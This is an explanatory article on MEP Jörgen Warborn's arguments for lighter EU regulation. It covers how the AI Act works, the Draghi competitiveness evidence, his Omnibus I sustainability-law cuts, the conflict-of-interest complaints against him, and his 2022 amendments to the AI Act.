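# Jörgen Warborn's case for light-touch EU regulation of digital technology and AI

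## Who Warborn is and how the AI Act works

Jörgen Warborn (born 1969) is a Swedish politician and former small-business owner who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. He belongs to Sweden's Moderate Party and, in Parliament, to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group. Both are centre-right. He argues that EU rules impose costs on European firms, especially small ones, and that Europe is falling behind the United States and China as a result. He therefore favours light-touch regulation of digital technology, with fewer new rules and none where an existing law already covers the risk.

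The main test of that argument is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024 and started loosening it soon after. The Digital Omnibus on AI (the AI omnibus), in force since July 2026, delays and simplifies parts of it. Warborn did not lead Parliament's work on either law.

### From Varberg to Brussels

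Warborn started his first company at 17 and later ran several small firms, mostly in IT and marketing, according to the EPP Group's profile *Jörgen Warborn*. He campaigned for Swedish EU membership in the 1994 referendum and became mayor of Varberg, a municipality on the west coast, after the 2010 election. He entered the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, in September 2014. The Riksdag's page *Jörgen Warborn (Mod)* lists him as a deputy member of the industry, taxation and finance committees before he left for Brussels. He has chaired his party's business council since 2016. He has worked on business policy throughout his career and took up technology regulation late, mostly as part of that work.

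His main field in the European Parliament is trade. He is the EPP's coordinator on the international trade committee, so he speaks for the group there and has a large say in which member gets which file. It is the only committee on which he is a full member. The European Parliament's Stockholm office lists him as a substitute on employment, industry and legal affairs. A substitute can speak and propose amendments but votes only when a full member of the group is away. He has worked on new rules as well as on cutting existing ones, and from 2021 he steered through Parliament a law that limits the greenhouse gas emissions of shipping fuel.

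His other platform is SME Europe, a lobby group for small firms that belongs to the EPP's party family. It elected him president on 3 September 2024. (An SME is a small or medium-sized enterprise, which EU law defines as one with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets.) On taking the post, he promised a better environment for small firms "by cutting red tape" (SME Europe, 2024). In a text on the website of another EPP member, Iuliu Winkler, SME Europe describes itself as the party's official business association and a bridge between policymakers and small firms.

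Transparency International EU and the EPP Group disagree about how to classify such a body. *Complaint on potential conflict of interest regarding Jörgen Warborn MEP* (Transparency International EU, 2025) treats it as an outside interest, a Belgian-registered association with an entry in the EU's lobby register. The EPP Group (2025) replied that it is a political organisation that the EPP funds and governs, and that Warborn's post is honorary. Both descriptions can be accurate. Either way, when Warborn talks about small firms, he is also speaking as the head of an organisation that exists to represent them. Since 2024 he has held a similar post at world level as president of SME Global, which the International Democracy Union describes as a centre-right network for small firms and start-ups in *SME Global of the IDU welcomes Jörgen Warborn as new President*.

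### How Parliament handles a proposed law

Generally, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can each amend the proposal. It becomes law only when both adopt the same text.

Inside Parliament, the work starts in a lead committee, or in two that share the file. One member becomes rapporteur, drafts Parliament's position and tries to build a majority for it. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate on its behalf. Committees with a secondary interest can adopt an opinion, which is in practice a list of suggested amendments that the lead committee can reject. An opinion has its own rapporteur and shadows, so a shadow rapporteur on an opinion is far removed from drafting Parliament's position. Once Parliament has settled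 its position, the rapporteur negotiates with the Council in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission present. Parliament and the Council then vote on the resulting text.

The AI Act went through all of these steps. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and Parliament gave it to two committees, internal market and civil liberties. The rapporteurs for their May 2023 report (European Parliament, 2023) were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. Other committees attached opinions, including one that Eva Maydell of the EPP wrote for the industry committee. Negotiators struck a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

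### Warborn's formal roles on AI

Warborn's earliest AI post was on the special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age, which Parliament ran from 2020 to 2022. The committee could make recommendations but not legislate. The EPP Group's published conclusions from the committee list him as one of the group's eight substitutes. Axel Voss, a German member, was the committee's rapporteur, and Maydell was the group's coordinator. Another substitute was Henna Virkkunen, who became the Commission's vice-president for technology in 2024.

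Warborn was shadow rapporteur for one committee's opinion on the AI Act. Parltrack's *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page in a database of Parliament's records, does not name the committee, but it was almost certainly transport, because he was a substitute there at the time and several of his amendments concern EU rules on cars. The transport committee adopted an opinion on the Act on 12 July 2022, which the European Parliament's *Avis de la commission des transports et du tourisme* (2022) credits to Josianne Cutajar, a Maltese social democrat. Parltrack also lists 95 amendments to the Act under Warborn's name, from a set numbered past 3,100. That is a fair amount of work for a member without a lead role, and the amendments are the best record of what he wanted from the law.

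Warborn followed digital policy steadily across his first term, again in an advisory role. Parltrack's *10 Shadow opinions of Jörgen WARBORN* includes five on digital matters: online services, the EU's data strategy, AI for consumers, semiconductors and the AI Act.

He had no rapporteurship on the AI omnibus either. Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* lists the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs on the AI file in both lead committees, and Warborn is not among them. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, and Arba Kokalari of the EPP wrote the report that the European Parliament (2026) published in March 2026. Kokalari is a Swedish Moderate like Warborn, so the two are easy to mix up. Warborn's own big simplification file was Omnibus I, which cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their supply chains.

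### What the AI Act demands, and of whom

The Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for. They apply to anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, so an American firm selling recruitment software in Germany has the same obligations as a Swedish one. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none.

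At the top are the bans. The original Act prohibited eight practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV footage indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education
- sorting people by biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
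- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places

The policing ban has exceptions, such as for finding kidnap victims, and these were among the most contested parts of the law. The AI omnibus added a ninth ban, on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It applies from December 2026.

Most of the AI Act's cost falls on high-risk systems, so most of the argument is about them. A system counts as high-risk in either of two cases. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a machine. Or its purpose may appear on a list of sensitive uses, which includes exam scoring, credit scoring, border control and the sorting of job applications. A system on the list is exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles individuals.

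A thirty-person firm that sells software for ranking CVs, for example, cannot use the escape clause, because ranking candidates means profiling them. The firm is a "provider", the Act's word for whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name. Before it sells any licences, it has to do roughly the following.

1. **Risk management.** It must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test for them, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the product is in use. Here the obvious risk is that the software marks down women or older applicants.
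2. **Data quality.** Its training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the firm must check them for bias.
3. **Documentation.** It must write a technical file on how it built and tested the system, keep that file for ten years, make the software log its own operation, and give customers usable instructions.
4. **Human oversight.** It must design the product so that a recruiter can understand its limits, overrule it and switch it off.
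5. **Accuracy and security.** The system has to perform consistently and withstand errors and attacks.
6. **Conformity assessment.** The firm must check the system against all these requirements, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark familiar from toys and kettles, and register the system in an EU database.

It also needs a quality management system, meaning written internal procedures covering all of the above. After launch, it must monitor the product and report serious incidents to the authorities. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

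Conformity assessment often doesn't involve an outside inspector. For recruitment software, the firm does the check itself. An independent certifier is required for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need one under older safety law. The firm's customers also have duties, but lighter ones. They must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell their workers about the system.

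The Act gives small companies simpler paperwork, lower assessment fees and priority access to "regulatory sandboxes", where a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision. But the CV-ranking firm still has broadly the same duties as a multinational with a legal department, which is the basis for Warborn's complaint about small firms. On the other hand, a biased ranking does the same harm to an applicant whatever the size of the firm that wrote the software.

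The duties for limited-risk systems are mostly about disclosure. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Providers of image, audio, video and text generators must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Everything else, such as spam filters and AI in video games, is minimal risk, and the Act adds almost no duties for it. According to the Commission, most AI systems fall into these two levels.

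General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because they have too many uses to be classified by purpose. Parliament and the Council added these rules to the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on such models. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other systems.

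### Fines and the original timetable

The Act caps fines at three levels. A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, including those on high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to SMEs. If the CV-ranking firm turns over €5 million a year, its maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is €150,000, while a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million. For a small firm, the cost of complying may well be a bigger worry than the penalty.

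The 2024 text brought the duties in by stages.

| Date | What was due to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight bans, and a duty on companies to make sure staff understand the AI they use |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most of the rules on fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment; transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
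| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The gap before August 2026 was partly meant to give Europe's standards bodies time to turn the Act's broad phrases into technical standards. Following these standards is voluntary, but authorities presume that a firm that follows an official one complies with the matching part of the law. Without one, our thirty-person firm has to work out what "sufficiently representative" data means and hope the regulator agrees. Maydell and Voss wrote in the EPP Group's conclusions that their group had insisted that standards and guidelines be ready before the Act took effect. The standards were late, and the AI omnibus postponed the high-risk duties days before the first of those duties was due to apply.

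## The claim that EU rules make European firms less competitive

Warborn's objections to AI rules come from a broader argument about the European economy, which he has made in Parliament mostly in debates on red tape, trade and investment. It has four premises:

1. Europe is falling behind the United States, China and other economic powers.
2. Regulation is a substantial cause of this.
3. The cost of rules falls hardest on small firms.
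4. Cutting rules would help Europe recover lost ground.

Warborn made this argument on 23 October 2024, when he opened a debate on EU bureaucracy for the EPP. Citing 15 years of growth figures, he told Parliament that Europe was "falling behind almost all economic powers around the world". He said that reducing the regulatory burden, above all for small and medium-sized firms, was one of the most important remedies and would make Europe more prosperous. (Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party, keeps a copy of his plenary speeches.) In March 2025 he said that businesses' costs had to come down, whatever people called the policy, because "that's how you get back to growth".

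He doesn't claim that regulation is the only cause. In November 2024 he told Parliament that almost every small business owner he meets names access to capital as one of their biggest problems. He proposed a European version of Sweden's investment savings account, which makes it simple for ordinary people to hold shares. He also wants more trade agreements, starting with the one with the South American bloc Mercosur. So the second premise is best read as a claim that regulation is among the main causes, and one that politicians in Brussels can address.

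The Commission already had a "one in, one out" rule, which offsets the cost of each new law with an equal cut elsewhere. Warborn welcomed the rule but pointed out that it only keeps the total burden constant. The EPP wanted "one in, two out". He also promised that the EPP would send back any Commission proposal that lacked a full impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits meant to accompany a major law.

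Few in the chamber disputed that there was a problem. Paulic reported in *MEPs agree on need to reduce administrative burden on businesses* that Stéphanie Yon-Courtin of Renew called the EU rulebook indigestible for small firms. René Repasi, a German social democrat, accepted digital tools and a change of mindset in public offices but rejected any lowering of standards.

### What Draghi found

In the same speech Warborn cited the Draghi report, which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, had delivered to the Commission the month before. Warborn presented it and Enrico Letta's 2024 report on the single market as signs of a "window of opportunity" to cut burdens, but took no figures from Draghi's. The EPP Group had already claimed some of the credit for Draghi's report, writing that it had "long been calling for many of these proposals",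 according to IEU Monitoring's *EPP Group shares Draghi's wake-up call on competitiveness and single market completion*.

Draghi's figures support the first premise, though less dramatically than the most quoted one suggests. According to that figure, which the European Parliament (2025) repeated in a resolution on his report, the gap between EU and American GDP grew from just over 15% in 2002 to about 30% in 2023, measured at 2015 prices. Much of the widening came from faster population growth in the United States. The gap in GDP per person, adjusted for differences in prices, grew from 31% to 34%. He attributed around 70% of that gap to lower productivity. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, which represents employers, shared his worry about productivity in *Views on Mario Draghi's report* (2024) but described Europe as "in many ways still a leading economy".

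European productivity has lagged behind American productivity mostly because of the technology sector. Draghi wrote that, excluding tech, the two had grown at about the same rate over the previous 20 years. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. Nobody in the EU had built a company worth more than €100 billion from scratch in the previous 50 years, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion were founded in that period.

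On the second premise, he blamed regulation in part. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states, and argued that inconsistent and restrictive rules hold back innovative companies at every stage of growth. But he gave at least as much weight to other causes:

- **Capital.** The EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States and 40% for China. Close to 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.
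- **Market size.** A company that wants to sell across the EU still faces different national rules, so it finds it harder to grow at home than an American rival does.
- **Energy.** European companies paid two to three times the American price for electricity and four to five times the price for natural gas.

His biggest request was for more investment, which he said the EU needed to raise by at least €750 to €800 billion a year, or around 5% of GDP. The European Parliament's *Institutional aspects of the Report on the future of European Competitiveness* (2025) gives the same figure.

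The third premise has good support because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. If a set of documents costs €100,000 to produce, that is 2% of sales for a firm that turns over €5 million and 0.001% for one that turns over €10 billion. The larger firm usually has more products to document, so the real difference is smaller, but the small firm still spends a larger share of its sales on compliance. In 2023, 55% of small firms called regulatory obstacles their biggest challenge, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *The competitiveness of the EU's small and medium-sized enterprises*.

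On the fourth premise, Draghi did recommend cutting red tape. He wanted the EU to deliver a promised 25% reduction in reporting duties and to aim for up to 50% for small firms. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. Warborn can fairly cite him in support of cutting red tape, as long as he also mentions the €800 billion a year in extra investment that Draghi called for.

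### How much of the lag comes from regulation

The Danish economist Bjørnskov observes in *De burde være Europas væksttog, men er det stik modsatte* (2025) that few economists have disagreed with Draghi's diagnosis, but they disagree fiercely about the cure. Free-market groups focus on the rules. EPICENTER's *The Commission's Simplification Agenda is a Start* (2025) blames weak growth on "self-imposed restrictions" that discourage investment and innovation. Stefan Körzell of the German trade union federation DGB argues in *Europe's Misguided Debate on Competition* (2026) that counting rules distracts from the question that matters, whether Europe invests enough. *Mario Draghi is not going to save Europe* (2026), a column in The Irish Times, accuses national governments of blaming Brussels while ignoring the real obstacles.

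Surveys can't settle whether EU rules make European firms less competitive. The European Economic and Social Committee cites a European Investment Bank survey in which 61% of companies called excessive regulation a major long-term barrier to investment. We can infer that managers dislike the rules and think about them when they invest, but not how much more they would have invested without them, or whether they had EU or national rules in mind.

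The timing of the EU's digital rules counts against the strongest version of the claim. The gap in GDP was already widening in the 2000s, but the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, began to apply only in 2018, and the AI Act entered into force in 2024. Neither can explain why Europe produced no Google or Amazon. Warborn could answer that he means regulation in general, including older rules on hiring, tax and insolvency. That is a better argument, but national parliaments write most of those rules.

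Bjørnskov's main point is that Europe is more than 30 separate economies whose problems are not equally large. This creates a further difficulty for the claim, because EU rules are broadly the same in Denmark and Italy and so can't explain the differences between the two. All member states might still do better with lighter rules.

The best way to isolate the effect of regulation is to compare firms that share a country, a capital market and a set of customers but face different rules. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen did this in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), using France, where many labour rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold, and that firms there respond less to new demand, presumably because growing would subject them to the rules. They estimated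 that the rules lower total innovation in France by about 5%.

This is evidence for Warborn's second premise, since neither capital nor market size can explain a drop at exactly that point. But it concerns national labour law, and a 5% loss is far too small to explain Europe's position in technology. It also counts against exempting small firms from rules, which Warborn often favours, because any size threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it.

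Capital and market size are also hard to separate from regulation. The EU market is fragmented largely because it has 27 sets of national rules, and the usual remedy is to replace them with a single EU rule. *Rules Without End*, from ECIPE, a free-trade think tank that wants less regulation, credits the EU with years of this kind of deregulation. The number of EU laws is therefore a poor measure of the burden, since some of them allow a Swedish firm to sell in Spain without hiring a Spanish lawyer.

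The fourth premise is the weakest. The Commission aims to cut administrative costs by 25% for all companies and 35% for small ones, which it expects to save €37.5 billion a year. That is around 0.2% of the EU's annual output and about a twentieth of the extra investment Draghi asked for. Vauchez (2026), in *Omnibus to Nowhere*, objects that nobody has demonstrated how such savings turn into growth. Supporters can reply that the figure covers only paperwork, not the products that firms never launched because of a rule. The French study shows that such losses exist, but it also shows that they come from particular rules. That is a better reason to look for those rules than to aim for a round percentage cut across the whole rulebook.

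### What Warborn cut: Omnibus I

Warborn was able to apply the argument to Omnibus I, which the Commission proposed on 26 February 2025. It mainly amended two laws. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive makes companies publish data on matters such as emissions and working conditions. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive makes very large companies look for human rights and environmental abuses in their supply chains and act on them. The EU first postponed the duties that most companies had not yet started on, a "stop the clock" measure like the one it later used for the AI Act. It then considered what the duties should be.

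Warborn's draft report of June 2025 went well beyond the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rapporteur Jörgen Warborn wants to simplify CSRD and CSDDD Directives* describes 82 amendments. Both laws would apply only to companies with more than 3,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Companies would first map the general risks in their supply chains, then examine only their risky dealings with direct partners. He also wanted to remove the duty to plan emissions cuts in line with climate targets.

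The thresholds moved several times before the end:

| Stage | Sustainability reporting | Supply chain checks |
|---|---|---|
| Law before Omnibus I | Mostly companies with over 250 staff | Over 1,000 staff and €450 million turnover |
| Commission proposal, February 2025 | Over 1,000 staff and €50 million | No change |
| Warborn's draft, June 2025 | Over 3,000 staff and €450 million | Over 3,000 staff and €450 million |
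| Committee text, October 2025 | Over 1,000 staff and €450 million | Over 5,000 staff and €1.5 billion |
| Parliament's position, November 2025 | Over 1,750 staff and €450 million | Over 5,000 staff and €1.5 billion |
| Final directive, February 2026 | Over 1,000 staff and €450 million | Over 5,000 staff and €1.5 billion |

Warborn got less than he asked for on reporting, but more than he asked for on supply chains. The final directive also dropped the climate plans.

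Hardly any of the companies that Omnibus I releases from these duties are small. Most have between 250 and 5,000 staff, and even the lowest threshold in the table, 250 staff, is where the SME category ends. The law is therefore an odd fit for an argument about the smallest firms. Small firms do gain indirectly, because the law limits what large companies can ask of their suppliers when reporting on their supply chains.

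The estimated savings were also modest. The Commission estimated that its February 2025 simplification proposals, which covered more than these two laws, would save companies about €6.3 billion a year in administrative costs, or less than 0.05% of EU output.

Four months after Warborn promised that the EPP would veto proposals that lacked an impact assessment, the Commission presented Omnibus I without one. It relied instead on closed meetings with invited organisations, and the European Ombudsman later found maladministration. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the main meeting, on 6 February 2025, at least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the Commission's list represented business and 13 were non-governmental organisations. Warborn still took on the file. In an interview with Coolset, a sustainability software company, published by Duurzaam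 Ondernemen as *Jörgen Warborn (EPP) on the Omnibus Proposal*, he said of his choice of 3,000 employees as the threshold, "This is not science," and added that the higher number would save more money.

### The majority to the EPP's right

Warborn first made a deal with the social democrats and Renew, and the legal affairs committee approved the text on 13 October 2025. In the EPP Group's *EPP drives simplification for EU businesses* (2025), he said that the vote would give companies more predictability. But on 22 October the full Parliament rejected his request to open negotiations with the Council, by 318 votes to 309.

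According to *#EPPgate*, a campaign page by the French conservation group BLOOM, Warborn and the national-conservative ECR group then tabled identical amendments in early November to remove the climate plans. On 13 November Parliament adopted deeper cuts by 382 votes to 249, with the EPP relying on the ECR and the far-right groups. Vauchez calls this a breach of the long-standing barrier between the centre and the hard right. Months earlier, Warborn had said in the Coolset interview that he would prefer to work with the centre and the Greens, but would find another majority if they showed no flexibility. Kokalari began her work on the AI omnibus after this vote, and European Newsroom mentioned the vote when it reported her appointment.

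Critics called the result deregulation. The Commission has always rejected the word, and its commissioner for simplification, Valdis Dombrovskis, insisted that the aim was to reach the same goals with less burden. "I don't mind the language of deregulation," Warborn told Coolset. "It's about cutting costs." He defended the changes by arguing that the original laws demanded of everyone at once a gold standard that the best Swedish companies had taken decades to reach, and that Europe needed growth to pay for defence and climate policy.

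His reply is candid, but in it he concedes Repasi's point. Removing the climate plans lowers the standard rather than making it cheaper to meet. Warborn had also supported such plans. According to BLOOM's voting records, he voted in June 2023 for amendments that required large companies to align their business with the Paris climate agreement. His change of position weakens the idea that the duty was always an obvious mistake, although politicians can change their minds for good reasons, and concern about growth was far greater by 2025.

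Businesses were also divided. BLOOM cites reporting by the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that companies including H&M, Ikea and Volvo asked politicians in June 2025 not to change the supply chain duties and called them "a strategic opportunity rather than a burden". This evidence against Warborn is weaker than it looks, because multinationals that have already paid for compliance departments can gain from a law that makes their rivals pay too.

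### The complaints against him

The lobbying records fit badly with a campaign on behalf of small firms. Kergueno and colleagues, who work for Transparency International EU, counted the meetings that Dombrovskis, his staff and Warborn had published since 2024. Less than 4% of them were with small firms or their representatives. Warborn's own share may differ, and general business federations also represent some small firms. But the researchers found that in 2025 he met organisations linked to American interests more often than those from any other country, including Sweden.

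On 15 December 2025, Transparency International EU and nine other organisations asked the European Parliament's advisory committee on members' conduct to investigate whether Warborn's presidency of SME Europe conflicted with his role as rapporteur. They acknowledged that he had listed the post in his general declaration of interests, but objected to a separate declaration of 20 March 2025, in which he stated that he knew of no conflict on this file. They also pointed to an SME Europe event the following month, where the programme listed him as its president for one item and, three hours later, as Parliament's rapporteur for another.

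BLOOM filed its own complaint the same day and accused him of concealing the post when he became rapporteur. That accusation goes too far, because he had declared the post, as Agence Europe's *several NGOs accuse Jörgen Warborn of conflict of interest* (2025) noted. The EPP Group replied that SME Europe has no companies among its members and that the complaints, which came days before the final vote on Omnibus I, were politically motivated.

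Under Parliament's code of conduct, a conflict of interest exists if a private interest "may" improperly influence a member's work, which is a low bar. But a member doesn't have to announce a conflict before speaking or voting if it is already evident from the general declaration. The file-specific declaration is therefore the more serious issue for Warborn. The ten organisations did not allege that he earned money from the post.

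Another complaint, in February 2026, concerned trips to Washington and his presidency of SME Global. Warborn told Aftonbladet that the EPP and Parliament had paid for the flights and that the International Democracy Union had paid for his accommodation in 2025. On 9 February he declared three hotel nights, which BLOOM says was after the 60-day deadline. He called the revelations a politically motivated attempt to discredit his work.

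The advisory committee, made up entirely of members of Parliament, had not answered the December complaint by 10 February 2026, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's *Enforcement set up by MEPs, for MEPs* (2026). Even if the committee finds a breach, only Parliament's president can impose a penalty.

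## What Warborn wanted from the AI Act

Warborn explained his view of the AI Act most fully in an interview with the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the text. The interview is undated, but its article number falls between those of pieces the Confederation published on 26 January and 26 September 2022, so it probably dates from the spring or summer of that year.

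### The 2022 interview

Warborn complained that public debate dwells too much on the risks of AI and is too sceptical about its potential. He gave the examples of lorries that avoid collisions and software that helps doctors pick the right treatment. He also applied his competitiveness argument to AI, saying the proposed rules were so expensive and restrictive that other countries would end up developing the systems Europeans use.

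He then said, "I'm not convinced that we need a technology-specific AI directive at all." Other laws already forbid intentional harm, discrimination and invasion of privacy, so he saw a risk of over-regulation.

If there had to be an AI law, Warborn wanted it to be based on risk and aimed precisely at high-risk uses, instead of taking a "shotgun-approach" to all AI. He also wanted it to be simple enough for firms that can't afford consultants. He thought authorities should help companies do the right thing rather than turn up afterwards "with a stick and a load of fines", and should interpret the rules identically in every country.

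The fallback is closer to what the EU adopted than his tone suggests, since the Commission's proposal was already based on risk and left most AI alone. It also conflicts with his doubt about having a law at all. Much of the existing law he relied on consists of EU directives, which each country writes into its own legislation and enforces through its own courts. Without an AI law, a software firm would face 27 versions of the rules on discrimination, and member states could add AI laws of their own. The AI Act, which he called a directive, is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. That is a good reason to have the Act if uniform rules matter as much as he said.

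The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (2022), an employers' organisation, made much the same case in January 2022. It argued that the Act should regulate what is illegal rather than what is desirable, and that legislators should fill any gaps with rules that don't single out a technology. Its head of digital policy, Carolina Brånby, sat on an AI advisory board that Warborn had set up, according to a press release from Nexer, an IT company whose chief executive was also a member.

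### The 95 amendments

Warborn's amendments are more specific than the interview and in places go further. He shared 63 of his 95 amendments with party colleagues. Parltrack's *63 Amendments of Tomas TOBÉ related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists the same 63, which are dated 13 June 2022 and went to the internal market and civil liberties committees. Its *63 Amendments of Arba KOKALARI related to 2021/0106(COD)* begins with the same ones. Warborn, Tobé and Kokalari were all Swedish Moderates, so it is safer to treat these 63 as the party's position than as Warborn's alone.

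The other 32 went to the transport committee in May 2022, and Warborn's Parltrack page doesn't show whether anyone else signed them. Many repeat changes in the joint set.

The table compares the main changes with the Commission's proposal and the final law.

| Subject | Commission proposal, 2021 | Warborn's amendments, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software built with any technique on a list, including statistical methods | A system that infers how to reach a goal; statistical methods off the list | Also based on inference; no list of techniques |
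| Recruitment software | High-risk, including tools that screen applications | High-risk only if it makes the final decision | High-risk, including tools that filter applications |
| New high-risk uses | Commission can add them within set areas | Commission must propose a new law | Commission can add them within set areas |
| Training data | Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete | Relevant and representative | Relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete |
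| Public register of high-risk systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €1 million or 1% | €15 million or 3% |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use | Banned, with exceptions |

The final Act includes two of Warborn's smaller requests almost word for word. It exempts systems that companies develop purely for scientific research, and it requires outside certifiers to keep costs down for the smallest firms. It's hard to credit Warborn with either, because Agence Europe reported that the lead committees had some 3,000 amendments before them, and the Council also wanted the research exemption. The requirement for certifiers also doesn't help a firm that sells recruitment software, because such a firm checks its own product.

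Warborn applied the existing-law argument in a joint amendment that would have exempted any system "already covered by sector-specific regulation" from the high-risk duties. The idea had support outside his group. In her draft for the European Parliament (2022), Josianne Cutajar, the social democrat who wrote the transport committee's opinion, also wanted to spare transport companies double or conflicting obligations. The committee adopted her opinion by 37 votes to four. In the final Act, cars, aircraft and trains mostly stay under their own safety rules, while the makers of many other products, such as medical devices, must follow both the Act and their own sector's rules.

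His most careful proposal in this area would have required the Commission to compare existing vehicle law with the risks and look for gaps before writing AI requirements for vehicles. In proposing his broader exemption, he assumed that existing law was enough, without requiring such a check.

His amendment on fines fits badly with his concern for small firms. He wanted much lower maximums, but he appears to have kept the Commission's rule that the higher figure applies to every company. If so, the CV-ranking firm, with €5 million in turnover, would have faced a maximum fine of €1 million for breaking the high-risk rules, compared with €150,000 under the final Act. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would have been €100 million instead of €300 million.

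He also wanted national governments to compensate companies for costs and lost revenue if the authorities took unjustified action against them. He wanted fines to start two years after the law took effect instead of one. The Act includes neither change.

### Facial recognition by police

The Commission proposed banning live facial recognition by police except to search for victims such as missing children, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority would normally have had to approve each use in advance.

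Warborn's amendments removed the ban on police use of live facial recognition, its exceptions and the approval rule from the binding articles, and put the technology on the high-risk list. In the recitals, which explain a law but don't bind anyone, he deleted numbers 18 to 20, on why the technology is intrusive and when police might use it, and reworded number 21, on approval. Under his amendments, police could have used live facial recognition for any purpose that other laws allowed.

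Warborn's views on crime explain this better than his case for light-touch regulation does. Banning police from scanning crowds costs small firms very little, and requiring a judge's approval costs them nothing. Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2022/2140(INI)* records that in February 2023 he called for an EU strategy to spread AI surveillance in public transport, which he said many women avoid because they feel unsafe. That June, Parliament instead backed a ban without exceptions. The Council then negotiated exceptions back in.

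Parliament approved the final Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and most of the EPP voted in favour. Parltrack lists no plenary speech by Warborn on the Act and doesn't give his vote, so it's unclear whether he supported the law in the end.

### The September 2025 seminar

On 23 September 2025 Warborn hosted a breakfast seminar in Parliament about simplifying technology rules. According to the summary in SME Europe's *From Red Tape to Growth*, he argued that regulation must target real problems and not impose "pre-emptive restrictions". This is the shortest statement of his position, though the wording may be SME Europe's.

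He also held up Sweden as a model, because early incentives had put computers in ordinary homes and helped produce a generation of entrepreneurs. Euronews (2026) similarly reports that in the 1990s the Swedish government gave companies tax breaks to supply their staff with PCs and invested millions in fast internet. The example is a good argument for tax breaks and public investment, but it provides little evidence about regulation.

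Martin Thelle of Implement Consulting said at the seminar that generative AI, which produces text and images, could add up to €1.4 trillion to EU GDP, including €275 billion in the public sector. He warned that complex regulation could cut AI's productivity gains by more than 30%.

The first figure, "up to €1.4 trillion", is a ceiling rather than a forecast, and equals around 8% of the EU's annual output. If the 30% applied to all of it, the loss would be over €400 billion, more than ten times what the Commission expects to save each year by cutting paperwork. What Warborn's case lacks most is evidence on products that firms never launched because of a rule, and an estimate like this could provide it. But SME Europe's summary gives no method or time period and doesn't name who paid for the work. It also doesn't explain which rules count as "complex regulation" or what Thelle compared them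 with. Without those details, a legislator can't use the 30% to decide what to cut.

Mignon Lebon, from the Dutch government's office in Brussels, replied that regulation is also a strength because it gives companies legal certainty, lets their systems work together and helps countries pool resources. Warborn had said something similar in 2022, when he told the Confederation that clear EU-wide rules would mean a lot to start-ups. The two differ mainly on how strict common rules should be.

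Maria Ramstedt of Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, warned that the duties for high-risk AI, on top of the rules for particular industries, could leave companies unsure what to do. She wanted a "digital omnibus" to map the overlaps. Two months later the Commission proposed a law with that name.

### Whether existing law is enough: ranking job applicants

The CV-ranking firm is a good test of Warborn's claim, because he himself gave discrimination as an example of something the law already forbids. The firm's software might mark down women, a problem real enough to meet his standard for regulation. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it penalised CVs containing the word "women's".

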